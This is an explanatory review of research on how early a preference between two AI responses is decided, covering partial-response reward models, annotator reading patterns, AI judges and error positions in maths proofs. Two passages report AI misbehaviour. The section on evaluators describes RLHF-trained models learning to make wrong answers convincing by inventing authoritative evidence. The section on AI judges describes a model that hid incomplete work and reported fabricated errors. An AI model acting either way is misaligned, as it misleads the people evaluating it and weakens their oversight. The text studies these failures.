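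Suppose the scores along a very short response are 0, 3, −1 and 2. The lookahead term is $4+1+9=14$ and the smoothness term is $9+16+9=34$. If the scores were 1, 1, 2 and 2, the lookahead term would be 2 and the smoothness term would be 1. In the main experiments, the smoothness term has a weight of 0.1 and the lookahead term 0.01.

Squared differences are useful here because the guess that minimizes them is the average. If two-thirds of the responses with an opening end up with a score of 3 and the rest with 0, the best score for that opening is 2. TCRM is therefore designed to forecast the average final score of responses that share an opening.

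In one set of examples, the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" gets the highest score. With "It is Rome", the score dips during the first two words and rises sharply at the third. With "Rome, also known as The City of Love", the score falls at the wrong nickname. In another example, a list of Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be, and the score drops at the 10. So the score can reflect evidence that comes late in a response, as well as evidence in the opening.

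Nikulkov trained both ordinary and TCRM reward models on 90% of the Skywork pairs and tested them on the other 10%. The largest started from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. With TCRM, it picked the chosen response from 88.9% of half responses and 93.6% of whole ones:

$$\frac{88.9-50}{93.6-50} = \frac{38.9}{43.6} \approx 0.89$$

The ordinary reward model got 60.1% and 93.5%, so its recovered share was 10.1/43.5, or 0.23. Both had the same starting model and data, and they judged whole responses almost equally well. Someone who had only the ordinary reward model would have concluded that the first half carries less than a quarter of the preference.

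Size matters too:

| Starting model | Reward model | Half responses | Whole responses | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | TCRM | 57.6% | 86.5% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | TCRM | 74.3% | 90.4% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | TCRM | 88.7% | 93.6% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | TCRM | 88.9% | 93.6% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 93.5% | 0.23 |

High prefix accuracy on new pairs shows that openings contain at least that much information about the labels, but low accuracy may only mean that the reward model is weak. This makes the genre hypothesis harder to confirm, because it predicts low prefix accuracy for proofs, code and reports. A reward model that can't evaluate half a proof would produce the same result.

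The share can also rise when a model becomes less accurate. When Nikulkov used the lookahead term alone with a weight of 0.01, a smaller model was 77.9% accurate on half responses and 92.7% on whole ones, a share of 0.65. With a weight of 1, the accuracies fell to 68.4% and 72.8%, but the share rose to 0.81. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies alongside the share.

The same method gave similar shares on other collections. When the training and test pairs came from the same collection, the shares were 0.82 for Skywork, 0.82 for UltraFeedback and 0.72 for HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The HH share is less certain because the labels are noisy and accuracy on whole responses was only 72.5%. None of these figures is broken down by genre.

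A high average doesn't rule out a genre in which the opening carries none of the preference. Suppose a tenth of the Skywork pairs were late-decided and the 32B model could only guess at them from the first half. If it got 93.2% of the other pairs right from their first halves, its overall prefix accuracy would still be 88.9%. A recovered share of 0.89 is therefore compatible with a small group of tasks that fits the genre hypothesis perfectly.

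The model used for the measurement also has to suit the texts. A TCRM model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Skywork had a share of 0.65, compared with 0.82 for one trained on Skywork. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a TCRM model trained on Skywork scored 23.7 out of 100, and one trained on mathematics scored 44.9. A fair comparison of genres would need training pairs from each genre.

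Even a well-trained TCRM model is only approximately right. Its error shrinks steadily through the response but is still above zero just before the end. The score often jumps at the token that marks the end, perhaps because the model writing the response could still add something right or wrong until then. For rejected responses, the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Nikulkov suggests that some mistakes are obvious early, while other responses can't be scored accurately until it is clear whether the correct answer ever appears.

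### Scoring openings with DPO's own probabilities

A model trained with DPO can also score responses. The score $s(y)$ in the DPO loss, called the implicit reward, is a sum over tokens, so summing over only the opening tokens gives a score for the opening.

Qi and colleagues applied this to Skywork pairs, using a Llama 3 model trained by DPO and the same model before that training. Agreement with the labels rose as they included more of each response, but it was already high for short openings. They found a similar curve for the human-written SHP responses.

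Nikulkov trained DPO-style reward models as a comparison for TCRM. Their recovered share was between 0.84 and 0.89 for starting models of every size from 0.6B to 32B parameters. For small models, they were a much better measure than TCRM. With the 1.7B model, the DPO-style reward model scored 75.3% on half responses, while TCRM scored 57.6%.

With the 32B model, though, the DPO-style scorer got 78.3% on half responses and 82.6% on whole ones. Its share of 0.87 nearly matches TCRM's 0.89, but it did worse than TCRM by more than ten points on half responses and eleven points on whole ones. Its share is high partly because it gains so little from the second half.

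That may be a property of DPO as well as of the responses. If training changes the model's probabilities mostly in the opening words, those words will dominate the sum, and a decisive mistake near the end will barely change the score. So this scorer can measure the same three meanings of "early" as a reward model, but training that mostly changes the opening words can distort the result.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that the implicit reward can only compare responses of the same length, because a longer response contributes more terms to the sum. The same problem arises when comparing two halves of different lengths. Comparing the first 100 tokens of each response avoids it, although 100 tokens may be most of one response and a small part of the other.

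### Following a trained model word by word

The fourth instrument measures early change. At each position in a response, the trained model and the reference model each give a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart those two sets of probabilities are:

$$\text{KL}_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

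Here $v$ runs over the possible tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose a response must begin with "Yes" or "No". The trained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, and the reference model gives it 0.4. The divergence is then $0.8 \log 2 + 0.2 \log \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.33. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token.

Qi and colleagues estimated the divergence at each position by sampling 1,000 tokens from the trained model, using prompts from two instruction collections. It was high for the first tokens and then fell sharply.

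A falling curve doesn't show that judges preferred the chosen responses because of their openings, since it could appear even if the training labels depended on the whole response. Both models are given the same preceding text, which limits what can sensibly come next. After "Yes, you can freeze it, but", they are likely to continue in similar ways, even if they would have started differently. The models also have more room to disagree at the start because a response can reasonably begin in many ways.

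In a related experiment, the researchers had the DPO-trained model write the first $t$ tokens of a response and the reference model write the rest. A reward model scored the full response. They repeated this with different values of $t$ and compared the results with a baseline that blended the two models' probabilities throughout.

A second version used the trained model only at positions where the KL divergence was above a threshold. Both versions got a higher reward than the baseline for the same total departure from the reference model.

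This is stronger evidence than the falling curve, because it shows that changing the opening improves the finished response, at least according to a reward model. A good opening can lead the reference model to write a better continuation. For example, if a response begins by correctly identifying the problem, the explanation that follows is more likely to be useful. But the reward may still come largely from that explanation. So the experiment shows where a small change in behavior has a large effect, but it doesn't show which parts of the response a judge would see as evidence of quality.

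This experiment avoided the difficulties with partial responses because the reward model scored only complete ones. But the prompts were general instructions, and the results are averages over all of them. Repeating the experiment with proofs would show whether a trained model's first lines help an untrained one finish them correctly.

### Openings that identify the model

Both ways of scoring openings can pick up who wrote a response instead of how good it is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text. The program was right 97.1% of the time on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing, and about half the time when it saw only the first token.

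The differences were hard to remove. In a similar test with four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words in the responses barely changed the accuracy, which means much of the difference is in which words a model uses.

A scorer can get a high recovered share on a prefix test by recognizing which model wrote each response, without judging quality. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of pairs, and the scorer always picks the response it thinks came from A. From half responses, it identifies A correctly 90% of the time, whichever model wrote the better response, so its prefix accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. From whole responses, it always identifies A, so its accuracy is 0.80. The recovered share is therefore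 24/30, or 0.80.

This is the same early forecast as in the invented pair about the train, but here it has a real cause. It is a particular risk when one model is much stronger than the other. For example, 100 of RewardBench's chat pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model.

The best protection is to take both responses from one model with the same settings. Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell apart responses that one model had written with different methods of choosing the next word, and it was right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two models from the same family isn't enough, because the program was right about 85% of the time for some pairs of Qwen2.5 models that differed only in size.

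Researchers who already have a mixed collection can look at the upsets, the pairs in which the usually weaker model won. In the invented case, the scorer would pick the winner in only 10% of these pairs when shown half of each response. A scorer that responded to quality should stay above chance, which is 50%.

### Plotting prefix accuracy by genre

No published study appears to plot prefix accuracy separately for chat answers, proofs, code and reports. The nearest is *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), which covers only mathematics problems. It plots how well a reward model separates correct from incorrect solutions as it is given more of each one. A reward model trained to evaluate partial solutions improved steadily, while a conventional one was much more erratic.

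Those plots show the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. The two solutions can answer different problems, so some of the result may come from recognizing easy problems. A preference pair avoids this because both responses answer the same prompt.

The missing study would need pairs of responses from each genre, both written by the same model, and a scorer trained on each genre. Researchers could then measure each scorer's accuracy on the first 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the responses, and on the full text. They should also test endings of the same lengths, to find out whether the signal is concentrated at the start or repeated throughout.

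A study would also have to show that a low result for a genre isn't caused by a weak scorer. One way is to plant an obvious error in the first quarter of some proofs and check that the scorer detects it from the opening. If it does, but still can't choose between ordinary proofs from their first halves, the preference between those proofs more likely depends on their second halves.

*RM-Bench* could provide a rough first comparison between mathematics and code. It has 529 mathematics pairs but only 228 code pairs. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error on the code pairs would be nearly 6 percentage points either way. Researchers would have to collect new pairs for long reports and written proofs.

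## How to tell whether annotators and AI judges read to the end

An annotator who stops halfway through two responses can compare only their first halves. Researchers can't tell from prefix accuracy whether a judge decided early or the evidence for the verdict simply appeared early in the responses. They also need information about the judge, such as where people looked or whether changing a late passage changes the verdict.

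Failing to read to the end matters most when the difference that should decide the choice comes late in the response. In the example about drilling into a kitchen wall, one answer ends with a cable warning, and annotators who never reach it will choose by tone or layout. They have even more reason to stop early when reading a long report. Hasty reading could therefore make every genre look like chat and hide the difference the genre hypothesis predicts.

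### What annotators skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing one. Their dataset, PreferRead, has 1,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH collection. Three people annotated each pair, and each of the 300 crowdworkers annotated ten pairs. All the text was blurred, and annotators moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

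Annotators rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones. The chosen responses were slightly longer, averaging 142 words against 130, so length doesn't explain the difference.

The mouse rested on only about 55% of the words in the responses. The researchers didn't expect close to 100%, because readers spend almost no time on words such as "a" and "the". If all the other words counted as unread, a typical response would have about 60 unread words, so the skip counts must use a narrower definition.

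De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognize the weaker response early and don't finish it. Rereading may also explain part of the difference. Annotators went back to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished with the response they chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. When annotators reread, they see words they missed the first time, so some of the extra reading may have come too late to affect the choice.

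The responses were short. The researchers left out the longest tenth of items, and the longest response they used had 338 words. Reading with a mouse is also unnatural. Some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, which could encourage skipping, while others felt it helped them focus. The averages also don't show whether everyone skimmed a little more toward the end or some people stopped reading.

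Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, worked in a laboratory with an eye tracker, which allows more natural reading. Their 24 participants each judged 30 pairs of responses, which averaged only 58 words. The participants' eyes did not stop on about half of the words. Skilled readers' eyes pass over many short and predictable words, so this doesn't mean that the participants left half of each response unread.

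Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses, even though their words were shorter on average. This could still be consistent with PreferRead, because a reader can puzzle over a strange phrase and then give up on the response. The researchers also defined "rejected" differently from PreferRead, using labels from the original collection that matched their own participants' choices only 58% of the time. They did not compare the beginnings and ends of responses, so their results can't confirm that people skip endings.

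Later work included longer responses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used webcams to track their eyes. The crowdworkers asked chat models their own questions about topics from Wikipedia. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. They usually reached the end of short responses quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time on the early part of long ones.

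Some workers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response. The researchers had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking the gaze data and the summaries that workers wrote of their conversations. An ordinary annotation project without these checks might have more workers who barely read.

Chang and colleagues also trained a program on features of this behavior, including how far into each response a person had read. It predicted 64% of choices between two responses, compared with about 55% for reward models that had only the text. The gain may be inflated because the researchers used all the data, including the test pairs, to select the most useful features. People may also read further because they already like a response, so the result doesn't show that reading further changed their choice.

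### Why agreement and effort are weak checks

In PreferRead, pairs of annotators who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the labels. But they measured quality by agreement, and annotators can agree and still be wrong. For example, two annotators who stop reading before the cable warning may both prefer the friendlier answer. To measure accuracy, researchers need pairs of responses for which they already know the better one.

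Written justifications don't prove that annotators read carefully. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants didn't report 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were about as long as usual. One participant praised the accuracy of a response they had just rejected.

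Some people may have noticed without objecting, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Even so, annotators can write a plausible explanation after choosing, from whatever is on the screen. So the 10 to 50 words of justification that Wang and colleagues required for HelpSteer3 are weak evidence that an annotator read both responses to the end before choosing.

Time spent can be misleading too, as an earlier experiment showed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, so few people could have read one in full. Another ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

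The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that InstructGPT used. For the questions, they tried two reward models trained on human judgments. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed two simple tests, to imitate how people check programs. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
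|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct. The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained models had become better at making wrong answers convincing, for example by inventing authoritative-sounding evidence.

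For the questions, the evidence that evaluators lacked time to check was in the passage, not at the end of the response, so the experiment is more about checking under time pressure than about skipped endings. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. But the experiment shows that human judgments can become less accurate without people spending less time on them.

### Where AI judges miss errors

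An AI judge normally receives the whole response as input, so it can't stop halfway through. But a passage can still have little effect on the verdict.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, which were mostly in Chinese and averaged a few thousand words. GPT-4o generated the errors, and five finance experts checked them. The researchers divided each document into three parts and compared how well nine models detected the errors in each part. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for four of the models and the average for all nine.

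| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Average of all nine | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

On average, errors in the middle were the hardest to detect and errors at the end were the easiest. He et al. compare this to how people best remember the first and last items in a list. But not every model fit the pattern. Qwen3-14B, which had the highest average score, did best at the beginning, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle. The average gap between beginning and middle was also less than one point.

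Each part may also have contained different kinds of errors. An impossible date such as February 30 is easier to detect than a growth figure that contradicts a table several pages later. A contradiction between two passages, like the one in the invented boiler report, has no single position. None of the nine models is current, and most were small even when the researchers tested them.

Annotators in PreferRead, by contrast, skipped the most words near the end, where most of these models detected errors best. If both patterns hold for preference judgments, an AI judge could catch a false last step in a proof that a hurried annotator never reaches, but miss a false step in the middle that the annotator would have read. Replacing people with AI judges would then change which faults go unnoticed, and might exaggerate how late preferences are decided in late-decided tasks.

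That comparison is loose, because one team recorded which words people skipped in short responses and the other counted errors found in long documents. He and colleagues did have two finance students check 100 of the documents. On a measure that combines how many errors they found with how many of their reports were right, the students scored 63.6 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 48.3. But the researchers give only the students' overall results, not their results for the beginning, middle and end.

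An AI judge can also report faults in a text without having processed all of it. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of planted errors when it received one document at a time, but only 2.8% when it received a large batch. Its output did not mention that the work was incomplete, and it listed invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of the documents. Checking each reported fault against the text would expose these inventions, but not the errors the model missed.

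More text does not always cause this much trouble. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked AI judges to find errors in answers based on source documents. When the right source was mixed in with ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that the judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Removing the source hurt them much more. In one test, the best judge without the source had an accuracy of 0.587 (chance is 0.5), while the worst judge with it had 0.775. So an AI judge may miss a fault because it lacks evidence, rather than because of where the fault appears. Benchmarks of AI judges on long texts measure overall accuracy, but they need to report accuracy by position to separate these causes.

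### What unread endings do to the labels

Suppose the decisive passage is at the end of each response. Annotators who reach it choose the better response 90% of the time, and the rest guess. If $c$ is the share who reach it, or the coverage, then the accuracy of the labels is

$$a = 0.9c + 0.5(1-c) = 0.5 + 0.4c$$

With half the annotators reaching the passage, 70% of the labels are correct. With 90% reaching it, 86% are correct.

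When a model learns a general pattern from many noisy labels, the number of labels it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their accuracy margin above chance. Here the margin is 20 points at 50% coverage and 36 points at 90%, and $(20/36)^2 \approx 0.31$, so about 3,100 labels at 90% coverage carry as much information as 10,000 at 50%. A developer could pay annotators up to three times as much per label to read to the end and still save money.

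Having several annotators vote on each pair is a less efficient way to make up for low coverage. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, which is slightly less often than a single annotator from the group with 90% coverage.

Accuracy is lower than with guessing if people who don't reach the passage always choose the more polished response and that response is always the worse one. It is then $0.9c$, which is 45% at half coverage. More labels don't help, because they repeat the same mistake. A majority of five annotators would be right only 41% of the time, and larger groups would do worse.

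Agreement between annotators would not show whether they had read to the end. If only a tenth of them reached the passage, accuracy would be 9%, but two annotators would still agree 84% of the time. Two annotators who both read to the end would each be right 90% of the time but would agree only 82% of the time.

In a real collection, the more polished response is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Suppose it is better in half of the pairs, and that the polish is visible in the opening. People who stop early are then right half the time, so the accuracy at each level of coverage is the same as with guessing:

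| What people do if they don't reach the passage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Accuracy at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 70% | 86% |
| Choose the polished response, which is always worse | 45% | 81% |
| Choose the polished response, which is worse half the time | 70% | 86% |

The first and last rows have the same accuracy but would give very different results in a prefix test. When people guess, the opening doesn't predict the label. When they favor polish and coverage is 50%, the polished response gets 75% of the labels, so a scorer that sees only the openings can match 75% of them. Seeing the full text doesn't raise this figure, because the polished response still gets 55% of the labels when it is worse. The recovered share is therefore $25/25$, or 1, even though everything that should decide the choice is at the end.

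At 90% coverage, the best possible scorer would match 55% of the labels from the openings and 86% from the whole responses. The recovered share would be $5/36$, or 0.14. The texts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many annotators reached the end.

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in the HH collection before training reward models. The models still learned most of the preference signal when the reversed labels belonged to the pairs with the clearest differences, but almost none of it when they belonged to the closest pairs. Wu chose which labels to reverse, so the experiment doesn't show which mistakes hasty annotators make.

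How often annotators agree isn't enough to estimate coverage. In the guessing example, two annotators at 50% coverage would agree 58% of the time. Real figures are close to this, with PreferRead's annotators matching the original HH labels 59% of the time and Wu's participants matching them 56% of the time. But people with different tastes, or pairs of nearly equal quality, would produce the same numbers.

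Moving the decisive passage from one response to the other gives a better estimate. Researchers could take the two answers about the kitchen wall and add the cable warning to the end of answer A for half the annotators and answer B for the other half. If everyone reads the warning and 90% choose the answer that has it, the share choosing A will differ between the groups by 80 percentage points. If only half read it, the difference will be 40 points, whether the rest guess or always favor the more polished answer.

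Researchers can find the full difference by repeating the experiment with the warning in the first sentence, although that position may also make the warning seem more important. The same experiment works for AI judges, with the warning at the beginning, middle or end of a longer response. Reading checks, such as a question about the last paragraph, can show that an annotator reached a passage, but the experiment also shows whether the passage affected their choice.

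## Mathematics and code: how early the outcome is settled

Many mathematics problems ask for a number or a formula, which a program can check against an answer key, so researchers don't need a judge to measure how early the outcome is settled. They cut a solution at some point, have the model finish it many times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. If 31 of 32 succeed, the outcome was nearly certain at the cut, whereas if only 16 succeed, it still depended on what the model wrote next.

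This test measures an early forecast, not early evidence.

### Cutting solutions halfway

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, ran this test on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote one solution to each problem. They kept the first half of each solution and sampled 32 continuations from it, then did the same with the first three quarters. They counted a solution as reliably on course if at least 80% of the continuations (26 of 32) reached the right answer.

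In 16.9% of correct solutions, the model could not yet reliably finish correctly from the halfway point, and in 7.1% it still could not from the three-quarter point. The figures for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were 18.9% and 8.6%. So in about five out of six correct solutions, the first half was enough for the model to finish correctly most of the time. These percentages exclude incorrect solutions, but a preference pair often contains one correct and one incorrect solution.

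Hwang and Kim designed PS-PPO to reduce the computation needed for training. In the usual method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution earns one reward for being right or wrong, and training uses every token. PS-PPO uses only the tokens before a random cutoff. To compensate, it gives more weight to tokens that are included less often. For example, a token included a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is included, so the average update is the same as with whole solutions.

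They compared several ways of choosing the cutoff, each of which kept 512 tokens on average. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Part of each solution used in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first 512 tokens | 83.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Random cutoff, all positions equally likely | 83.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
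| Random cutoff, early positions more likely | 84.6% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Random cutoff, adjusted to each prompt | 85.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Whole solution (DAPO, a strong existing method) | 85.2% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

Adjusting the cutoff to the prompt worked best, and favoring early positions was not clearly better than treating all positions alike. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap between 10.0% and 16.7% is two problems. On MATH-500, the best and worst cutoffs differ by eight or nine problems.

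If the useful part of a solution were always near the start, favoring early positions should have helped more. But this is weak evidence, because the random cutoffs all produce the same update on average. Comparing them therefore shows more about how noisy each one makes training than about where in a solution the information is.

### Easy problems look settled from the start

A model that solves a problem 95% of the time from scratch will probably also solve it about 95% of the time from the middle of a typical solution. The first half doesn't explain that success rate, because the outcome was already predictable before the first word. To measure what an opening contributes, researchers have to compare success rates with and without it.

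Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, tested Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on MATH-500 problems that it could solve at least once in four tries. The model was right 87.6% of the time when it started from scratch, 89.0% when it started from the first 10% of an existing solution, and 94.0% when it started from the first half.

The exact gain is uncertain. The from-scratch figure comes from a majority vote among eight answers, while the other figures appear to be averages over eight continuations. Voting usually scores higher than averaging, so the opening may add more than 1.4 points. In another comparison in the paper, from-scratch voting scores 71.8% over all 500 problems, which is oddly low for a model that gets 82% with a single solution.

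On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the first 10% of a solution added 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, and the first half added 4.7 to 8.8 points. So the first half helps, but much less than the high success rates suggest.

Wang and Zhu also looked for the earliest point in a solution at which most continuations were right (at least six or seven out of eight, depending on the model). For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, this point came 13% of the way through solutions to the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32% of the way through the hardest. For the smaller Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the figures were 31% and 63%. Difficulty therefore changes the result a good deal within a single genre, so researchers who compared easy chat questions with hard proofs could mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference between genres.

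A test of how early the outcome is settled is more useful if it compares a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, because knowing that a problem is easy doesn't help anyone choose between two solutions to it. The test would cut both solutions halfway and continue each many times. If 90% of continuations succeed from the first half of the right solution and 30% from the first half of the wrong one, the first halves strongly predict which solution is right. If 60% succeed from both, the difference between the solutions arose in the second half.

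Even when the opening of a solution strongly predicts the outcome, a judge may not be able to tell. Wang and Zhu cut solutions off 10% of the way through and forced Qwen3-32B to answer immediately. The forced answer was right on 34% of problems, but when the model could continue freely from the same point, at least six of eight continuations were right on 70% of problems. One problem asked for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50, so the opening had set up a correct solution that did not yet include the answer. In reasoning mode, an annotator normally wouldn't see the opening, because it is part of the model's hidden reasoning.

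An outcome that looks settled can also change. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's success rate on MATH-500 was 81.0% when it continued from the first half of a solution and 67.5% when it continued from the first 90%. A limit on the length of the continuations may explain some of that drop. But in 29 cases, Qwen3-8B wrote the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, and stopping early would have fixed the error.

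### What an opening word can change

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the first two tokens of a response can change both its style and its accuracy. The researchers studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat models. On MATH-500, the open model Olmo-3-7B was right 42% of the time. When the researchers made every response begin with a period, two line breaks and "Okay", it was right 78% of the time. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was right 75% of the time. When a response began with "Answer" instead, the model tended to give a short answer without working through the problem.

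The word "Okay" has no mathematical content, but it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of the model's training, so it makes similar reasoning more likely to follow. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

The position of "Okay" also mattered. Accuracy was 38% without it and 69–71% when it was added at the first or second paragraph, but only 23–30% when it was added at any paragraph from the third to the sixth.

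Openings like this could make a preference look as if it were settled early. When Olmo-3-7B chose its own openings, 50% of its correct answers began with the period and line breaks, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. Suppose the same rates held within each problem, and a scorer saw only the first token of one correct and one incorrect answer. It could pick the answer with this opening, or guess if both or neither had it. It would be right with probability

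$$0.5 \times 0.86 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5 \times 0.86) = 0.68$$

An answer key identifies the correct response every time, so the recovered share at a token with no mathematical content would be 18/50, or 0.36. The real figure is probably lower, because the model may use this opening more often on problems that are easy for it.

Reinforcement learning made such openings more common. For Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright" followed by a comma, and training raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.58. The reward depended only on the final answer, yet the trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens. A reward that depends entirely on the end of a response can therefore change how the response begins. Forcing an opening may have less effect in chat models, whose training has already made some openings much more likely than others.

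### One gap can sink a proof

A solution to a final-answer problem can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that early errors in a model's reasoning led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, errors in the middle 27.4% and late errors 22.5%. In the remaining cases, the model corrected the error or reached the right answer without depending on the faulty step. Task difficulty had a larger effect than the position of the error.

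Solutions with the right final answer often contain errors in their working, which a check against an answer key would miss. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions line by line. Among those with the right final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems.

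In a proof, by contrast, a single gap can make the whole argument fail, even in the last line. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and each is sound with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The whole proof is then sound with probability $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. If a reader checks the first ten steps and finds them sound, that probability rises only to $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that the proof fails.

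A flaw in the first half, on the other hand, settles the matter. Take a pair with one sound and one flawed proof, and a perfect checker who reads only the first half of each. If the first error is there, the checker picks the sound proof, and otherwise has to guess. If a share $f$ of flawed proofs have their first error in the first half, the checker is right with probability $f + (1-f)/2$, and

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{f + (1-f)/2 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = f$$

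In the 20-step example, $f$ is about 0.58. So the positions of first errors roughly predict how much of a careful judge's preference between two proofs should come from the opening. This prediction ignores style and pairs in which both proofs are flawed.

### Where first errors fall

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of first errors came in the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH problems, and between the second and sixth steps for the olympiad-level problems.

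The solutions were short, so a low step number can still fall late in a solution. Flawed GSM8K solutions averaged 5.3 steps, so the first four steps are most of the solution. Flawed olympiad-level solutions averaged almost nine steps, so the sixth is past the middle. Dividing each error's position by the length of its solution would give $f$ directly, and this would be quick because the published data include the steps and the error labels.

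First errors also come early partly by definition, because later mistakes don't count. *FaithSieve* (2026), which tests systems that check written proofs, similarly looks for the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the solutions because annotators couldn't agree. If the errors in those solutions were subtle or hard to place, the remaining errors would be easier to find than usual.

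*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), which does adjust for length, had models write research-level proofs about algorithms that plan routes for robots. On average, the first error came 24% of the way through a proof. This rose to 30% when the prompt included relevant background results, and to 31% when it also included the ratio to be proved. Proofs with higher scores for reasoning tended to go wrong later.

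Averages this low suggest that a large share of the errors came in the first half, though an average doesn't give the exact share. That counts against the simplest version of the genre hypothesis, in which proofs are usually decided late. A judge able to follow the argument could often have rejected these models' proofs without reading the second half. More capable models might produce flawed proofs that stay sound for longer, in which case proofs would be decided later as models improved.

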